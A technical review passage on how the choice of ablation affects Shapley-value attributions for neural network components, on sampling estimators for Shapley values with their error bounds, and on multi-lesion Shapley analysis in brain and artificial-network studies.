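Even within one row there are choices. Mean ablation can use one mean for all token positions or a separate mean for each. If every prompt follows the same template, the separate means still contain information about it, such as where the second name appears. Resampling can draw a new prompt for each component or use one prompt for all of them.

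An ablation can lower performance for two reasons, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion, which researchers usually want to measure, is the loss of information about the prompt. Spoofing happens when the replacement adds false information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or receives a combination of signals that never arose in training. For example, if one head's output indicates "Mary" and a resampled head's output indicates "John", the later layers receive conflicting signals.

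Optimal ablation is meant to minimize spoofing. It replaces a component's value with the constant that gives the lowest average loss, and no other replacement that is independent of the prompt can do better. Zero and mean ablation each use a single constant, and resample ablation's loss is an average over many constants, none of which beats the best one. The optimal constant contains no more information about the prompt than these replacements do, so any extra loss they cause must come from spoofing.

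*Every Ablation Is a Dose* puts the different replacement values on one scale. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) had four language models judge whether statements were true, and paired each true statement with a false one. On their dose scale, +1 is a neuron's normal activation on the statement, −1 is its activation on the paired statement and 0 is the midpoint. If a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, replacing it with 4 gives a dose of 0, which removes the difference between true and false. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, twice as far from the midpoint as the false statement. Zero ablation here exaggerates the signal for "false" instead of removing the difference. Most of the downstream directions they tested responded in proportion to the dose between −1 and +1, and the response levelled off below −1.

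Unusual inputs are hard to avoid in a game with many coalitions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, for most shapes that natural activations can form, swapping coordinates between them eventually produces an unnatural combination. If natural activations lie on a circle, for example, taking the horizontal coordinate from (1, 0) and the vertical one from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is off the circle. The paper also measures the effect in three common kinds of intervention. Some of these departures are harmless. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) builds test cases for identifying the harmful ones, using added pathways that have no effect on ordinary benchmark prompts. It also cites work by Vaidyanathan and colleagues in which patching estimates contain interaction effects that grow with the distance between the original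 activation and its replacement. A more distant baseline can therefore produce larger Harsanyi dividends in the same network.

### Two small games that depend on the ablation

Suppose a network outputs a₁ + a₂, the sum of its two components' outputs. The first component always outputs 10. The second outputs 2 on the current prompt and averages 0 over all prompts. Because the network is additive, the order in which the components are restored doesn't matter, so each component's Shapley value is its output minus its baseline.

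| Ablation | Value of component 1 | Value of component 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Mean | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Zero ablation makes the first component five times as important as the second, while mean ablation gives it a value of zero. Both results are correct because the methods measure different things. Without the first component, the output would fall by 10, but that component does nothing to distinguish this prompt from any other. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) states the general rule that zero ablation removes a head's average output and its variation, whereas mean ablation removes only the variation.

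In the second game, the network outputs a₁ × a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the outputs of its two components. Both are 1 on the current prompt. On other prompts, each is 1 or −1 equally often, and the two are always equal on any single prompt. The researcher uses resample ablation and averages over the draws. One version draws each absent component's value from a separate random prompt, while the other draws both values from one shared prompt.

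| Intact components | Average output, separate prompts | Average output, one shared prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| 1 only | 0 | 0 |
| 2 only | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.5 | 0 |

If both replacements come from the same prompt, they agree and the product stays 1. Restoring one component breaks the agreement half the time, which lowers the average output by 1, and restoring the other raises it by 1. Each component therefore gets the average of −1 and +1, which is zero. This reflects that the prompt's output is the same as every other prompt's. Mean ablation and replacements from separate prompts both give each component 0.5, but mean ablation replaces each component's output with 0, a value neither component ever outputs.

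Sundararajan and Najmi's random-baseline game takes the values of all absent features from one randomly drawn example, while other work on input features draws each feature separately. A third game, common for features, averages only over examples that match the current one on everything in the coalition. It fails for components for the same reason that Sundararajan and Najmi give for continuous features. If no other prompt produces exactly the same activation in any component, fixing one component leaves only the current prompt to average over, so every component gets an equal share. On a diabetes dataset, Sundararajan and Najmi found that adding a tiny amount of noise to the features made all ten attributions identical.

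The same game can credit features that the model never uses. In one example, the model computes y² and never reads x, but x and y each receive 11.25. *InstaSHAP* (2025) criticises baseline games for the opposite fault, overemphasising the model's algebraic structure at the expense of the data's statistical structure. Researchers studying components usually want to know about the algebraic structure.

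### Experiments that change the ablation

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports a real case of the additive example. The language model Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Yavuz selected twelve neurons and measured the effect of ablating each of their 4,096 subsets. Setting all twelve to zero reduced the margin between the right and wrong options by 27%, while doing the same to twelve random neurons had almost no effect. Ablating the selected neurons also reduced the margin by 24% on ten new questions. By the usual standards, these neurons matter for knowing capitals.

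Replacing the same neurons' activations with their averages, or with their values on other capital questions, left the margin almost unchanged. These activations were nearly constant across questions, with a typical deviation of 0.12 and a typical size of 2.53. Yavuz did not compute Shapley values, but by the efficiency property they would sum to 27% of the margin with zero ablation and about zero with mean ablation.

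Zero ablation and resampling gave similar results in a second experiment, which used questions that need two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Yavuz selected neurons in Qwen3-1.7B by their zero-ablation effect. Zeroing these neurons lowered the margin by 1.31 times its original size, and resampling them from other questions lowered it by 1.37 times. The neurons were sensitive to the content of the question, so the choice of baseline mattered much less.

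Li and Janson compared the ablations on every attention head and MLP block of GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. They measured how much loss each ablation causes, and how closely its ranking of the components matches the ranking from counterfactual ablation.

| Ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Loss under optimal ablation as a share of the loss under this one (median component) |
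|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, zero ablation causes about nine times as much loss as optimal ablation. By the argument above, the excess is spoofing. The correlations are weaker evidence that optimal ablation is the best method, because counterfactual ablation is only one possible standard. They do show that zero ablation can rank components considerably differently from the other methods.

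The choice of ablation can also change conclusions about circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested whether circuits extracted from one band of inputs work better on that band than on others. With resample ablation, they had a small advantage that was statistically significant in every model. With mean ablation, the advantage was not significant in any model, and with zero ablation it disappeared and in two models reversed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cautions that under mean ablation the circuits' shared core had almost no accuracy left in the larger models, so there was little to compare.

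In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), circuits for completing a programming task in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B worked when edges outside the circuit took their activations from a corrupted prompt, but scored 0.00 under mean ablation. A circuit for the same task in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92 under mean ablation. Sensitivity to the type of ablation seemed to grow with the number of ablated edges. This matters more for Shapley values than for leave-one-out effects, which ablate only one component at a time. The choice of ablation can also change which attribution method looks best. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) found that gradient-based methods that did well with patched activations did much less well with zero ablation.

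Other experiments found little difference.

- *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranked 24 groups of components in GPT-2 small by their effect on factual recall. The first layer's MLP came first under zero ablation, mean ablation and swaps between prompts, although the sizes of the effects differed.
- *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that learns from examples to add one to every sum. Ablating the heads responsible made it return to ordinary addition on every test, whichever of three ablations the researchers used.
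- *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found that the circuit it had identified remained the most damaging set of heads to remove under zero ablation. The accuracy of a model that kept only selected heads was more erratic.
- In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024), scores that came from halving components' activations also predicted the effect of setting them to zero.

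Large effects on well-defined tasks seem to survive a change of ablation. Results diverge when differences are small, when much of the network is ablated, or when a component has a large constant output. These experiments show how v(S) changes with the ablation, but none of them recomputed Shapley values under several ablations. The effect on the Shapley values depends on which coalitions change most.

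### Matching the ablation to the question

Zero ablation is the natural choice for deciding which heads to prune, because pruning removes a head permanently. Mean ablation is the better choice if the researcher plans to keep the head's average output as a constant. Mean and resample ablation are suited to finding which components carry information about the particular prompt. Counterfactual ablation narrows this to information about one difference, such as which name appears, but it requires pairs of prompts that match in every other respect, and Li and Janson point out that for many behaviours nobody knows how to construct them. *Thinking Sparks!* used zero ablation because the feasible versions of mean ablation barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It therefore treats large effects only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are removed completely.

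Optimal ablation has a further complication in a Shapley game, because the best constant for a component may change when many other components are also ablated. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, fits one vector for each component by starting from the mean and running up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent on the task loss, then reuses these vectors throughout. The guarantee of least loss applies only when a component is ablated on its own. Refitting the vectors for each coalition would require a separate optimisation for every value of v(S). Reusing the single-component vectors gives a well-defined game, but some of its coalitions may still suffer from spoofing.

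Evaluating the fully ablated network once under each candidate ablation takes very little compute and gives v(∅), and with it the total v(N) − v(∅) that the Shapley values divide among the players. In the additive example, this would have shown totals of 12 and 2 before any orderings were sampled.

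## Estimating Shapley values by sampling

Games with more than about twenty components have too many coalitions to evaluate them all, so researchers estimate Shapley values from a random sample of coalitions. The error depends on the sampling method, the game and the number of runs.

### Permutation sampling

In *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013), Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues credit the standard sampling method to Castro and colleagues. For a network, it works as follows.

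1. Ablate every player and record v(∅).
2. Draw a random ordering of the components, with every ordering equally likely.
3. Restore the components one at a time in that order. After each restoration, run the network and record the change in score as that component's marginal contribution.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are m orderings, or permutations.
5. Average each component's m contributions.

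Starting from the intact network and ablating components in the reverse order visits the same coalitions and gives the same numbers.

The estimate is unbiased for any m, because a component's Shapley value is its mean contribution over all permutations and each draw picks one of these at random. The contributions within a permutation also sum exactly to v(N) − v(∅), because every coalition's score except the first and last is added once and subtracted once.

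The individual estimates can be inaccurate even when their sum is exact. Suppose we sample two orderings of the three-head game, B, C, A and C, A, B. C gets the full 3 in the first ordering and A gets it in the second. The averages are 1.5 for A, 0 for B and 1.5 for C, which add up to 3, but the true values are 0.5, 0.5 and 2.

### The cost for 144 heads

Restoring 144 heads one at a time, in the order given by a permutation, produces 143 coalitions between the fully ablated network and the intact one. Each coalition's score is used twice, as the "after" of one restoration and the "before" of the next. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, note that this halves the number of evaluations compared with sampling each contribution separately.

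Maleki and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to find how many permutations are enough. If a component's marginal contributions span a range r, the estimate is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ when

m ≥ r² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so restoring a head can change it by −1 to 1, and r is 2. Estimating one head's value to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 74,000 permutations. Extending that guarantee to all 144 heads at once means dividing δ by 144, which raises the number to about 173,000. At 143 evaluations per permutation, that is about 25 million evaluations. Held and Yang used 512 examples per evaluation, which would bring the total to almost 13 billion runs of the network.

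The number is so large because the inequality covers the worst case, a head that adds 1 half the time and subtracts 1 the other half, so that its contributions have a standard deviation of 1. If the actual standard deviation is 0.02, the standard error after m permutations is 0.02/√m. It falls to 0.001 after 400 permutations, which take about 57,000 evaluations.

Maleki and colleagues warn against relying on the standard error alone. The usual confidence interval assumes that the average follows a normal distribution, which is exactly true only in the limit of infinitely many samples. For example, a head that raises accuracy from 0 to 1 in one out of 200 orderings and does nothing in the rest has a Shapley value of 0.005. A sample of 400 orderings misses every one in which the head matters about 13% of the time, and the researcher then reports a value of zero with a standard error of zero.

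An empirical Bernstein bound takes advantage of a small observed variance without assuming a normal distribution. Maurer and Pontil (2009) prove one in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*. Rescaled to a range r, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ the true mean exceeds the sample mean by at most

√(2V ln(2/δ) / m) + 7r ln(2/δ) / (3(m − 1)),

where V is the sample variance. The first term shrinks with the variance. The second accounts for rare large contributions that the sample may have missed, and it falls faster as m grows. The table applies each method to the same task, keeping all 144 heads within 0.01 with 95% confidence when the standard deviation is 0.02.

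| Method | What it relies on | Permutations | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | The range | 173,000 | 25 million |
| Chebyshev | The true variance | 11,500 | 1.6 million |
| Empirical Bernstein | The range and the sample variance | 5,000 | 0.7 million |
| Normal approximation | The sample variance, and no rare large contributions | 50 | 7,000 |

With 400 permutations, the empirical Bernstein bound is about ±0.11, nearly all of it from the second term. The normal approximation gives about ±0.004. The true error is probably much closer to ±0.004, but only the Bernstein bound comes with a guarantee.

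Held and Yang used a similar bound to decide when to stop sampling each attention head of XLM-R. They stopped once the lower limit on the head's Shapley value was positive, and later pruned the heads whose upper limit was negative. Three separate runs identified the same heads for pruning. The stated 95% confidence is somewhat overstated, because they set the range to 1 although changes in accuracy can span 2, and because the confidence level applies to one check of one head, whereas the procedure checks 144 heads repeatedly. Their method extends Neuron Shapley, which saves evaluations by cutting orderings short (truncation) and concentrating samples on uncertain components (bandit sampling).

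### Noise from the prompts

The bounds above assume that v(S) is measured exactly. In practice v(S) is an average over a sample of prompts, which adds a separate error. If every permutation uses the same 512 prompts, adding permutations only brings the estimates closer to the Shapley values for those 512 prompts. Suppose a head's Shapley value varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error from the choice of prompts is then 0.1/√512, or about 0.004, which is about four times the standard error of 0.001 from 400 permutations.

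Within a permutation, however, all coalitions should be scored on the same prompts. Suppose a network has an accuracy of 75%, and restoring a head corrects its answer on 2% of prompts and spoils it on 1%. With 512 shared prompts, the measured change of 0.01 has a standard error of about 0.008, because only the prompts whose answers change contribute to the noise. Using different prompts before and after the restoration raises the standard error to 0.027. Sharing prompts reduces the noise whenever the two scores have a positive covariance, which is likely for coalitions that differ by one component.

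Aghilar and colleagues extend this idea to pairs of components. They evaluate a coalition with neither component, with each one separately and with both, using the same random replacement values for absent players in all four cases. This reduces the variance of the measured interaction if the covariances between scores of coalitions that differ by one component add up to more than those between coalitions that differ by two. They checked this condition on synthetic models. In their ten-head game they score all 1,024 coalitions, so there is no error from sampling coalitions, but each score still depends on random draws. By their bound, keeping every score within 0.01 of its expected value with 95% confidence would take about 53,000 draws per coalition if the loss has a range of 1.

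If the researcher draws a new batch of prompts for each permutation instead of reusing a fixed sample, the spread between permutations reflects noise from both the prompts and the orderings, and the ordinary standard error covers both. This requires two extra evaluations per permutation, because the researcher has to measure v(∅) and v(N) again on each batch. If the score is an average over prompts, each prompt can have its own random ordering. This gives the smallest error for a fixed number of runs, because it produces the most independent draws.

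### Stratifying by coalition size

Stratified sampling estimates a component's mean contribution at each coalition size separately and then averages these means, which removes the noise from the random choice of size. In the three-head game, C contributes 0 to the empty coalition and 3 to every other coalition. One sample at each size therefore gives C's value exactly, while each permutation sample gives 0 or 3.

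*Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) proves that stratified sampling, with the best allocation of samples to sizes, never has a higher variance than permutation sampling with the same number of contributions. But stratified sampling usually samples each component separately, so each contribution takes two evaluations instead of about one. It is therefore more efficient only if it cuts the variance by more than half. It also needs many evaluations to start with. For 144 heads and 144 sizes, one sample for each pair of head and size takes about 41,000 evaluations, as many as 290 permutations.

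The best way to divide samples among coalition sizes depends on how much contributions vary at each size, which the researcher doesn't know beforehand. Maleki and colleagues derive a rule that gives more samples to larger coalitions, where their bound allows contributions a wider range. But a network's accuracy has a ceiling, so contributions may vary most at small or middle sizes. A short pilot run is a better guide to dividing the samples.

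*Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023) introduces SVARM, which estimates a component's value as the weighted average score of coalitions that include it minus the weighted average score of those that don't. Each evaluation helps estimate the values of all the components, so they don't need separate samples.

### Pairing a permutation with its reverse

A simpler improvement is to follow each random ordering with its reverse. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) prove in *Shapley Values* that one such pair gives the exact values if the game has no interactions among three or more components. This works because the Harsanyi dividend of two heads goes to whichever comes later in the ordering, so averaging an ordering with its reverse gives each head its correct half. For 144 heads, one pair takes 286 evaluations plus the two endpoints.

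With a trio, one ordering gives the dividend to the last head, and the reverse ordering gives it to the head that was first. The middle head gets nothing, although its Shapley value includes a third of the dividend. A single pair is therefore not exact for the three-head game, which has a trio dividend of −3. The orderings A, B, C and C, B, A give estimates of 0, 1.5 and 1.5 for A, B and C. Pairing still reduces the variance compared with two independent orderings, from 1 to 0.5 for C's estimate and from 0.625 to 0.5 for A's.

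Pairing can also waste half of the evaluations. Suppose a model answers correctly whenever at least two of three heads are intact. The middle head in the ordering then gets all the credit, and it stays in the middle when the order is reversed. The reversed ordering therefore gives the same result as the first, and the variance of the estimate is twice that from two independent orderings.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) give a general explanation in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. Shapley values depend only on the differences between each coalition's score and that of its complement, the set of all the other components, and pairing cancels everything else. In the two-out-of-three game, the scores of a coalition and its complement always add up to 1, so there is nothing to cancel and pairing only reduces the number of independent samples.

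In the tests in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021), a more elaborate method that spreads orderings evenly around a sphere was always more accurate than both independent and paired sampling. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe paired sampling as easy to implement and close to the best in practice.

### Weighted regression

Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP replaces averaging with a regression. It fits an additive model, in which each component adds a fixed amount φ(i) to the score, by minimising

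Σ w(S) × [v(S) − v(∅) − Σ over i in S of φ(i)]²,

with the weights

w(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of size |S|. The sum runs over all coalitions except the empty and the full one, and the φ(i) must add up to v(N) − v(∅). If the regression includes every coalition, the fitted amounts are exactly the Shapley values, even when the game is far from additive. In practice, KernelSHAP samples coalitions with probabilities proportional to the weights and fits the model to those. For 144 heads, about 18% of the samples contain a single head or lack a single head.

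With 144 heads, the sampled regression needs at least 143 different coalitions to have a unique solution. It is consistent, meaning that its estimates converge to the true values as the sample grows, but it is not strictly unbiased. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) derived an unbiased version and compared the two over 250 runs on a census dataset. The original had almost no bias and a much lower variance, so they recommend it. They also suggest sampling each coalition together with its complement, which usually reduces the error.

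When each sampled coalition is paired with its complement, the KernelSHAP regression, like paired permutations, is exact for games without interactions among three or more components. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that if a model contains separate circuits whose effects on the score add up, a single permutation gives each circuit's total exactly, leaving noise only in how that total is divided within the circuit. KernelSHAP doesn't guarantee exact totals. In a game with ten players, however, paired KernelSHAP was more precise for the same number of evaluations.

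The most efficient sampling probabilities are flatter than KernelSHAP's. Li, Yu and Low (2026) prove in *Adalina* that, for a bounded score, the best probability of choosing coalition size s in the unbiased version is proportional to 1/√(s(n − s)). Coalitions with one head present or one head absent then make up 6% of samples instead of 18%. They also give an exact condition for pairing to help this estimator, which always holds if the product of a coalition's score and its complement's is positive on average. Accuracy satisfies this, but a logit difference may not because it can be negative.

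### How the estimators compare

Fumagalli and colleagues tested estimators on eight games with 14 to 101 players, using about 100 evaluations per player. The players were words or image patches in the two games that came from neural networks, and columns of data tables in the other six. The table gives the mean squared error relative to permutation sampling in three of the games.

| Estimator | 14 words, DistilBERT | 16 image patches, vision transformer | 101 columns, crime data |
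|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SVARM | 0.60 | 0.48 | 5.6 |
| LeverageSHAP | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| OddSHAP | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| FFD-RD | 2.6 | 4.4 | not run |

LeverageSHAP is a version of KernelSHAP that samples every coalition size equally often. In all eight games, its squared error was 3 to 16 times lower than that of permutation sampling. The squared error of permutation sampling is inversely proportional to the number of permutations, so it would need 3 to 16 times as many to match LeverageSHAP. OddSHAP, the new estimator, first fits a set of decision trees to find the most important interactions, then includes them in the regression. To add any interactions, it needs more than ten evaluations per player, or about 1,440 for 144 heads.

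FFD-RD assumes that there are no interactions among five or more players. It was the most accurate method on one of the tree-based games but among the worst on both neural networks, where Fumagalli and colleagues found that such interactions remain strong. This result is a reason to be cautious with any estimator that assumes simple interactions in a network.

Chen and colleagues found that the best method also depends on how many players matter. Paired KernelSHAP converged fastest on datasets with 10 and 79 features. With 280 features, the fastest methods were those that sample each feature separately and spend more samples on features whose contributions vary more. Adding 100 useless features to the smallest dataset also favoured these methods. They may suit attention heads too, since Held and Yang found that many heads have Shapley values near zero.

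These benchmarks all use input features as players. To check the ranking of estimators for components, a researcher can choose ten or twelve heads, compute their exact Shapley values and measure each method's error.

### What to report

Readers need a confidence interval for each component and the number of permutations and prompts used. The two permutations in a pair are not independent, so each pair counts as one sample. For KernelSHAP, Covert and Lee show how to estimate the uncertainty from the sampled coalitions and forecast how many more a run needs. In small games, *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (2026) avoids evaluating the same coalition twice, so the estimated variance can fall to zero once every coalition has been sampled.

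A paper that ranks components should also give intervals for the differences between their values. Suppose two heads have values of 0.010 and 0.008, each with a standard error of 0.001. If the errors are independent, the difference of 0.002 is only 1.4 standard errors, so the order of the heads is uncertain. If both estimates come from the same permutations, the errors are not independent, and the researcher should compute the difference within each permutation, then the standard error of those differences.

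Repeating the whole estimation with several random seeds shows how stable the ranking is. Useful measures are the rank correlation between runs and the number of components that appear in the top 20 in every run. Each run should draw new prompts as well as new orderings, because runs that use the same prompts share the error from sampling those prompts.

The paper should report v(N), v(∅) and the gap between v(N) − v(∅) and the sum of the estimated values. The gap is always zero for KernelSHAP and for permutation sampling, even after a single permutation, so for these methods it is no evidence of accuracy. It is informative for estimators that sample each component separately. If 144 heads have independent errors with a standard error of 0.001 each, the gap should be around 0.012, and a much larger gap suggests a bug or underestimated standard errors.

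A gap can also mean that the method leaves something out. Bouchaffra's pruning formula drops the trio's dividend, so in the three-head game it gives 1.5, 1.5 and 3, which sum to 6 instead of 3. Some methods close the gap by dividing it equally among the components. Chen and colleagues note that this always brings the estimates closer to the true values overall, but a paper that does this should still report the gap before the correction.

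## Multi-lesion analysis from brains to deep networks

The sampling methods above assume that a researcher can ablate any set of components. Neuroscientists usually can't, because accident and disease determine which parts of a patient's brain are damaged. They still used Shapley values to analyse brain function as early as 2004, and researchers have since applied the same method to an artificial network with billions of parameters.

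### From single lesions to coalitions

Lesion studies traditionally infer what a brain region does from the abilities that people or animals lose when it is damaged. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, explain that even a careful version of this inference can fail because regions interact. The careful version compares two lesions. If damage to one region disrupts speech but not vision, and damage to another disrupts vision but not speech, the two abilities seem to be independent and located in different places. In the Sprague effect, known from experiments on cats since 1966, a lesion in one hemisphere disrupts vision and a second lesion in the other hemisphere partly restores it. Someone who saw only the first lesion would conclude that vision depends on the damaged region.

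The first attempts to use several lesions at once did not involve game theory. *Who Does What?* (Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, 2000) estimated each neuron's contribution from a small set of lesions and used the estimates to predict the effects of larger ones. *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) chose the contribution values that best predicted a network's performance after multiple lesions. On small networks controlling simulated agents, these predictions were significantly better than those from single lesions.

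In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (2004), Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues replaced the fitting criterion with Shapley's axioms. In their method, multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis (MSA), the brain regions are the players, the undamaged regions form the coalition, and v is the subject's performance.

### Filling in the missing coalitions

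Each patient in a stroke study has one pattern of damage, and the damaged regions are usually not destroyed completely. MSA therefore needs a predictor, a statistical model trained on the observed patients to estimate the score for every other pattern. Zavaglia and colleagues had data on 148 stroke patients and divided each hemisphere into eight regions, giving 256 coalitions per hemisphere. Their preferred procedure had four steps.

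1. Measure what percentage of each region the stroke damaged, and score the patient on a standard scale of stroke symptoms.
2. Label a region as lesioned if the damage exceeds the median for that region, and as intact otherwise.
3. Train a support vector machine, a common machine-learning model, to predict the score from the eight labels.
4. Predict the score for all 256 patterns and compute the Shapley values from the predictions.

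After the second step, the patients with damage on the left showed only 37 different patterns, so most of the 256 predictions were for patterns that no patient had. Scores in the sample ran from 0 to 21, and the predictor came within 3 points of a patient's true score 54% of the time, compared with 36% for randomly shuffled scores.

Errors in prediction can matter far more than errors from sampling orderings. When Zavaglia and colleagues used 100 random orderings instead of all the coalitions, the regions' ranking hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.98 for the left hemisphere and 0.95 for the right. When they trained the predictor on percentages of damage instead of lesioned and intact labels, the new ranking's correlations with the original were −0.21 and −0.05. Correlations over eight regions are imprecise, but these give no sign that the two rankings agree. Evaluating more coalitions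 would not have fixed this, because the scores came from the predictor.

### Spatial attention in cats

Cooling a brain region switches it off temporarily, so animal researchers can choose their lesions and reverse them. Cooling a cat's posterior parietal cortex or superior colliculus on one side makes the animal neglect the opposite half of its visual field. Cooling a region on the other side as well reverses the deficit. *Fair localization of function via multi-lesion analysis* (Keinan, Kaufman, Sachs and colleagues, 2004) used experiments of this kind as a test case for the method.

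Zavaglia and Hilgetag (2016), in *Causal functional contributions and interactions in the attention network of the brain*, analysed how well cats turned towards objects on their left. They treated two regions in each hemisphere as players, giving 16 coalitions, and had to predict the scores that no experiment had measured. The two right-hand regions made the largest positive contributions, and the left-hand regions made negative ones. Regions in the same hemisphere overlapped in function, while regions in opposite hemispheres had positive interactions. The values changed little when the input scores changed gradually but were sensitive to categorical changes.

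A simplified game with one region per side reproduces the signs. The score is 1 if the cat turns to the left normally and 0 if it neglects that side.

| Working regions | Score |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Right only | 1 |
| Left only | 0 |
| Neither | 1 |

The right region adds nothing when it joins the empty coalition and 1 when it joins the left region, so its Shapley value is 0.5. The left region subtracts 1 when it joins the empty coalition and adds nothing when it joins the right region, so its value is −0.5. Their joint dividend is 1 − 1 − 0 + 1 = 1. Cooling the left region alone changes nothing, so its leave-one-out effect is zero, and its harmful influence appears only when the right region is off.

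### A study of 107 stroke patients

Ofir-Geva, Meilijson and colleagues (2023), in *Use of multi-perturbation Shapley analysis in lesion studies of functional networks*, applied MSA to arm movement in 107 people one to three months after a stroke, 58 with damage to the left hemisphere and 49 to the right. They divided each hemisphere into 26 regions. Their predictor estimates the score for a pattern of damage as a weighted combination of the patients' scores, giving much more weight to patients with similar damage. They also added two imaginary patients, one with no damage and a perfect score and one with total damage and a score of zero.

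Because 26 regions form 67 million coalitions, Ofir-Geva and colleagues predicted scores only for the 83,682 patterns with at most five lesioned regions. Heavily damaged brains add more noise than information to the estimates. But the marginal contributions computed from the patterns they used cover only 5 of the 26 coalition sizes, which together carry about a fifth of the Shapley weight. The results are therefore closer to leave-one-out effects than full Shapley values would be.

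After right-hemisphere damage, regions that carry out movements had the highest values. On a scale where the average region has 3.85, the ventral brainstem had 28.9, the primary somatosensory cortex 22.2, the primary motor cortex 21.0 and the basal ganglia 13.1. After left-hemisphere damage, three regions stood out with values of about 7 each, and two of them help plan movements. Ofir-Geva and colleagues concluded that control of the arm is spread over more regions in the left hemisphere than in the right.

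The predictor explained only 7.2% of the variance in scores for the patients with left-hemisphere damage and 13.1% for the others. A weak predictor pulls all the values towards an equal share. Ofir-Geva and colleagues corrected for this by stretching the values apart, on the assumption that most regions play no part in the task. But they used the unstretched values to measure how widely each hemisphere spreads its control, so the weaker predictor for the left may explain part of the difference. The same measure did not differ between the two groups in simulations, but the simulated scores were exact sums of three regions' activity, without the noise that weakens a predictor on real patients.

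The simulations also tested whether MSA could find the three regions, out of 26, that determined the score. It found about 75% of them and wrongly flagged 10–15% of the other 23, so a typical run flagged about two correct regions and two or three incorrect ones. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* describes a larger test with the lesions of 581 patients, in which some simulated functions depended on two interacting regions. MSA and a machine-learning method that also considers all regions together were consistently more accurate than two methods that consider one region at a time.

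### Every lesion in a small game-playing network

Researchers don't need a predictor for an artificial network, because they can make any lesion and measure the result. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, used an evolutionary algorithm to design a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. Twelve neurons received a compressed version of the last two screens, and six output neurons each represented an action. The network's average score was 337, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a typical person.

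Fakhar and Hilgetag lesioned each neuron and each connection on its own, with 512 trials of 16 games per lesion. To lesion a neuron, they cut all its connections. For the multi-lesion analysis, they sampled 1,000 orderings of the neurons and 1,000 of the connections, which gave about 70,000 combinations of lesions. The single-lesion and multi-lesion analyses disagreed about several parts of the network. Inputs are labeled with negative numbers, and 0 → 0 is a connection from neuron 0 to itself.

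| Part | Effect of lesioning it alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 0 | Almost none | Highest of all neurons |
| Connection 0 → 0 | Largest loss of any lesion | Highest of all connections |
| Connection −4 → 0 | Almost none | Strongly negative |
| Neurons −5 and 4 | Score rises | Not among the harmful neurons |

Cutting neuron 0's connection to itself did more damage than cutting all eleven of its connections, including that one. The activity of the neurons explains why. Neuron 0 stands for "no action". Input −4 excites it, and its self-connection suppresses it. Without the self-connection, neuron 0 outcompetes the other outputs and the player mostly stands still. Cutting the connection from input −4 as well restores the score. The two connections interact like the two sides of the cat's brain, with the self-connection corresponding to the right region and −4 → 0 to the left. Multi-site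 lesions gave −4 → 0 a negative value, which the leave-one-out effect missed entirely.

This mechanism does not explain why neuron 0 itself ranks first. Lesioning the neuron removes both connections at once, which leaves the score unchanged in the simplified game. The neuron's high value must come mostly from coalitions in which other neurons are missing, and Fakhar and Hilgetag did not identify those coalitions.

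They also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between the neurons' activity. Lesions that changed these correlations more also lowered the score more, whereas Shapley values had no such relation to the correlations. The agreement between the two single-lesion measurements is only weak support for the single-lesion ranking, because both came from the same lesions and neither could reveal an effect that requires two lesions.

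Fakhar and Hilgetag treat a value of 80 as about 23% of the network's score of 337, without subtracting the score of the fully lesioned network. If the fully lesioned network scored the same as random play, the values would sum to 189, and 80 would be 42% of the total.

### One value for every pixel

Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, extended the method to contributions that change over time. They found that a unit's recorded activity may reveal little about its contribution, because later parts of the network transform it. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, generalised this to outputs of any shape. They treat every element of the output, such as a pixel, as a separate game and call a unit's array of values its Shapley mode. If a network generates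 32 colour images, each filter's mode has a value for each of the three colour channels of every pixel in every image.

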